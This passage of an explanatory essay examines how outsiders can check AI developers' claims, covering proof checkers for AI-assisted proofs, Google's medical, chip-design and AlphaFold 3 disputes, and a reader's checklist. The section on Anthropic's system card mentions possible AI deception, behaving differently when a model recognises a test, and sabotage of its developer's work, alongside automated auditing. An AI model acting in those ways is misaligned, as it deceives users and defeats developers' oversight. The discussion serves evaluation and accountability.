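The last check was necessary because Lean has had serious bugs. In September, Trail of Bits used a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1 to get Lean to accept a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The main reason to use several checkers is that a proof that exploits a bug in one probably won't get past another that someone else wrote in a different language. Two of the checkers used on Alpöge's proof also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory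 is sound.

Checking on this scale takes powerful computers. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, Buzzard ran out of memory trying to compile the code. He made no claims about it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Sutherland ran the check on the Riemann proof at MIT and had seen at least three other checks by the next day. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* reports that he put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero".

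The proof also settles one of OpenAI's October results, that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above ⅞. This follows from the Riemann hypothesis, so it holds even if OpenAI's own argument contains a mistake.

The joint statement covers only the original hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims a more general version, on which many other theorems depend. The checkers don't show how much of the work Claude did or how much help it needed. Readers know this only from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. Even simple details can be wrong. News reports repeated his remark that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he later apologised for a joke about that figure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). In early December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to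 award him its prize.

OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory was harder to judge. The committee of physicists that had kept the manuscript secret released it after about a month, in response to criticism. It also published assessments, which are mainly about whether the Lean code agrees with the written claims. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues that those claims are not what OpenAI had advertised. OpenAI described one part as completing the Standard Model of particle physics, but Woit points out that the construction has no Higgs field, which that model requires. Woit is a harsh critic and had read the material quickly, but his objection is about what the theorem means, which can't be settled with a proof checker. Nobody outside the committee could have raised it during the month the manuscript was secret.

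### Google's breast-cancer system

Readers can check a proof without access to the system that produced it. But most claims about AI concern how well a system performs, and in several well-known cases scientists had to assess such claims without access to the system.

In January 2020 McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, mostly at Google, published *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* in *Nature*. On American mammograms, the system reduced false alarms by 5.7 percentage points and missed cancers by 9.4 points compared with the original readings. Google did not release the training code or the trained model. It said that releasing the code was not feasible because the code relied on internal tools and hardware.

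Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues objected in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (*Nature*, October 2020). The group included John Ioannidis, the critic of "stealth research". They showed that Google's paper left out settings another team would need to train the system's three neural networks, such as some of the learning rates, which control how much each training step changes a network. They also argued that relying on internal tools did not justify keeping the code secret, since other scientists could still read it to see what Google had done.

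In the same issue, Google's team published some of the missing details and defended withholding the rest. It argued that unsupervised use of medical software could harm patients, that a trained model might reveal private information about the people in its training data, and that developers of medical technology needed a sustainable business. The first two concerns are serious, but a team at New York University had already published the weights of its own breast-cancer model.

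The critics had shown only that nobody else could check Google's results, not that the results were wrong. The extra detail let other teams attempt something similar, but they couldn't get the American scans Google had used, so a different result would have been hard to interpret.

For a doctor, a trial matters more than the code. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) compared standard screening with screening supported by another company's AI system, in a trial of more than 80,000 women in Sweden. The system helped radiologists find at least as many cancers with 44% less reading work. The researchers didn't need to know how the company had built it. Their results aren't evidence about Google's system, but they show how outsiders can check a performance claim while the method stays secret.

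### Google's chip-design system

In June 2021 Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in *Nature*. They described an AI system for arranging the parts of a computer chip and reported that it took less than six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Google released much of the code in January 2022, but not the chip designs used for training or the trained model.

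Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the work, but had to reconstruct some parts from a program that Google had released without its source code. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they reported that simulated annealing, an optimisation method from the 1980s, usually did better than Google's system. They also found that the released code started with positions for the chip's parts from a commercial design tool, a step the *Nature* paper hadn't mentioned. Kahng retracted the favourable commentary he had written for *Nature* on Google's paper. In September 2023 the journal warned readers that the performance claims were in question.

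Google replied in detail in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024). It objected that the San Diego team had used much less computing power, had tested older kinds of chip, and hadn't first trained the system on other chips, a step the *Nature* paper had presented as essential. Google said its method didn't need the starting positions, and pointed out that it had used the system in several generations of its own AI chips. *Nature* published an addendum by Google's team in September 2024 and let the paper stand. Google released a trained model that month.

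The missing parts made it hard to interpret the failed replication. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that the system works as Google claims. If it does, a team with everything it needs will fail to reproduce the results 10% of the time; if it doesn't, the team will fail 90% of the time. After a failure, the observer's confidence should fall to

(0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 21%.

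Now suppose the team lacks the trained model and the original chips, so that it would fail 60% of the time even if the system worked. The same failure then reduces the observer's confidence to only 61%. By withholding these parts, Google protected its claim from a damaging test, whether or not it intended to. Google also couldn't easily vindicate itself if the claim was true.

Google's use of the chip-layout system is evidence that it is useful, because a company has little reason to put bad layouts in its own chips. But outsiders can't see how much engineers changed those layouts or what other tools would have produced.

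### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. When *Nature* published the paper in May 2024, DeepMind described the method in pseudocode, which outlines a program but can't be run on a computer. Scientists could also use AlphaFold 3 through a website, at first for only ten predictions a day, but they couldn't test most potential drugs there. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs.

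More than 1,000 people signed a letter of protest to *Nature*, whose policy normally required authors to share code. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, said he had asked for the code repeatedly and never got it. *Nature* defended its decision to publish without the code, partly by citing the risk that people would use the model to design dangerous molecules. Days after publication, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and it did so on 11 November. It let academics apply for the weights for non-commercial use.

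Baidu, the start-up Chai Discovery and a group at MIT had already released models similar to AlphaFold 3 by mid-November, and MIT's was free for companies to use. Ligo Biosciences, a small company that was also rebuilding AlphaFold 3, reported apparent mistakes in the published pseudocode that the reviewers would have found hard to spot without running the program.

These reproductions are good evidence that the method works, but finding out when it fails requires testing the models on unfamiliar cases. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaFold 3 and three of its imitators on structures published after the models' training data ended. All four did much worse on structures unlike those in the training data. A chemist looking for a new kind of drug needs to know this, and the researchers could measure it only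 because they could run the models on molecules of their choice.

| System | What Google withheld | For how long | What outside checking changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer screening | Some training settings | Nine months | Google published a fuller description of the method |
| | Training code and trained model | Still withheld when Google licensed the technology in 2022 | Nobody outside could repeat the result |
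| Chip design | Code | Seven months for most of it | Critics found an undisclosed starting point and strong older methods |
| | A trained model | 39 months | Google could dismiss earlier replications as incomplete |
| AlphaFold 3 | Code and weights | Six months | Other teams reproduced the method and measured where it fails |

In these cases, outside checking showed where the main claim applied and which alternatives worked equally well. A developer's own paper is often least reliable on those points. The checking did not show that the main claim was false in any of these cases.

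### A safety claim from a system card

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a low rate of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them cause harm. Anthropic judged the model about as well aligned as its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Part of the evidence came from an automated audit in which one AI model converses with the model under test and another scores the transcripts.

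The public can verify how the released model behaves in conversations. Anthropic had already published Petri, a free tool that runs this kind of audit, so anyone who can pay for the computing can try it on both models. A small test won't show much. If one model misbehaves in 1% of conversations and the other in 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 conversations with each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Readers can also check whether the figures in the card are consistent with each other.

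**A vetted outsider could verify** more, given the right access:

- whether the scoring model judged Anthropic's transcripts correctly
- how a version without safeguards behaves
- whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test
- whether its training rewarded harmful behaviour.

METR learned something about the last of these from Anthropic's private answers when it reviewed a separate risk report on the same model.

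Unless an evaluator can inspect complete records, readers have to take Anthropic's word for part of the claim. They have to trust that nobody trained the model on the audit's scenarios, and that Anthropic didn't pick the best-scoring of several versions or leave out an embarrassing test. They also have to trust that Anthropic would have noticed misbehaviour by copies of the model working inside the company, where a model may have access to systems that customers never see.

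Members of the public can therefore gather good evidence that Opus 4.6 treats ordinary users about as well as Opus 4.5 did, but they can't rule out the more dangerous possibility that it would sabotage its developer's work.

### A checklist for readers and reviewers

A missing detail should lower a reader's confidence in a claim if developers withhold that kind of detail more often for false claims than for true ones. Suppose they withhold their test questions for 30% of true claims and 60% of false ones. A reader who starts out 90% confident in a claim gives it odds of 9 to 1. Learning that the questions were withheld should halve those odds to 4.5 to 1, which lowers the reader's confidence to about 82%.

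The reductions in the table are rough judgements, because nobody has measured these rates. They start from 90% confidence, which suits a careful team with a good record. A reader who starts lower should apply the same change to the odds.

| Question | If the answer is no, or unknown | 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim exact enough to turn out wrong? | Give it no weight until it is | – |
| Has the developer explained its method? | No change for a self-contained result; otherwise take a quarter off the odds | 90% or 87% |
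| For a long proof written by AI, has a computer checked it, and have experts checked the statement? | Halve the odds | 82% |
| Can outsiders run the system on their own questions? | Halve the odds | 82% |
| Is it clear how the developer scored the test, and that the answers weren't in the training data? | Halve the odds | 82% |
| Did the developer compare its system with the best alternative? | Halve the odds that it is an improvement, but not that it works | 82% |
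| Does the developer say how many attempts it made, including failures? | Divide the odds by four if it could have picked the best of many | 69% |
| Has an independent team with everything it needed repeated the result? | Take a quarter off the odds if the result is new; halve them if others have had a year to try | 87% or 82% |
| For a process claim, have outsiders who are free to publish seen the records? | Divide the odds by four | 69% |
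| Has the developer given a reason for withholding and a date for reconsidering? | Take a quarter off the odds | 87% |

Some of these items overlap, and a reader should count only one when the same missing evidence explains several. For example, if nobody outside the developer can run a model, it isn't surprising that no independent team has repeated its score. If the developer also gives no count of attempts, the odds would fall from 9 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1, or 53%. Nobody should rely on such a score for a decision about safety, though the developer isn't necessarily lying.

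A reviewer can ask for the missing item before the paper appears. If the developer refuses to publish code, the reviewer can ask to run it confidentially, or ask the journal to find someone who can. If that fails, the reviewer can list the unchecked claims and ask the editor to print the list with the paper. If *Nature* had printed such a list with the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024, its readers would have learned that a reviewer had asked for the code and not received it.
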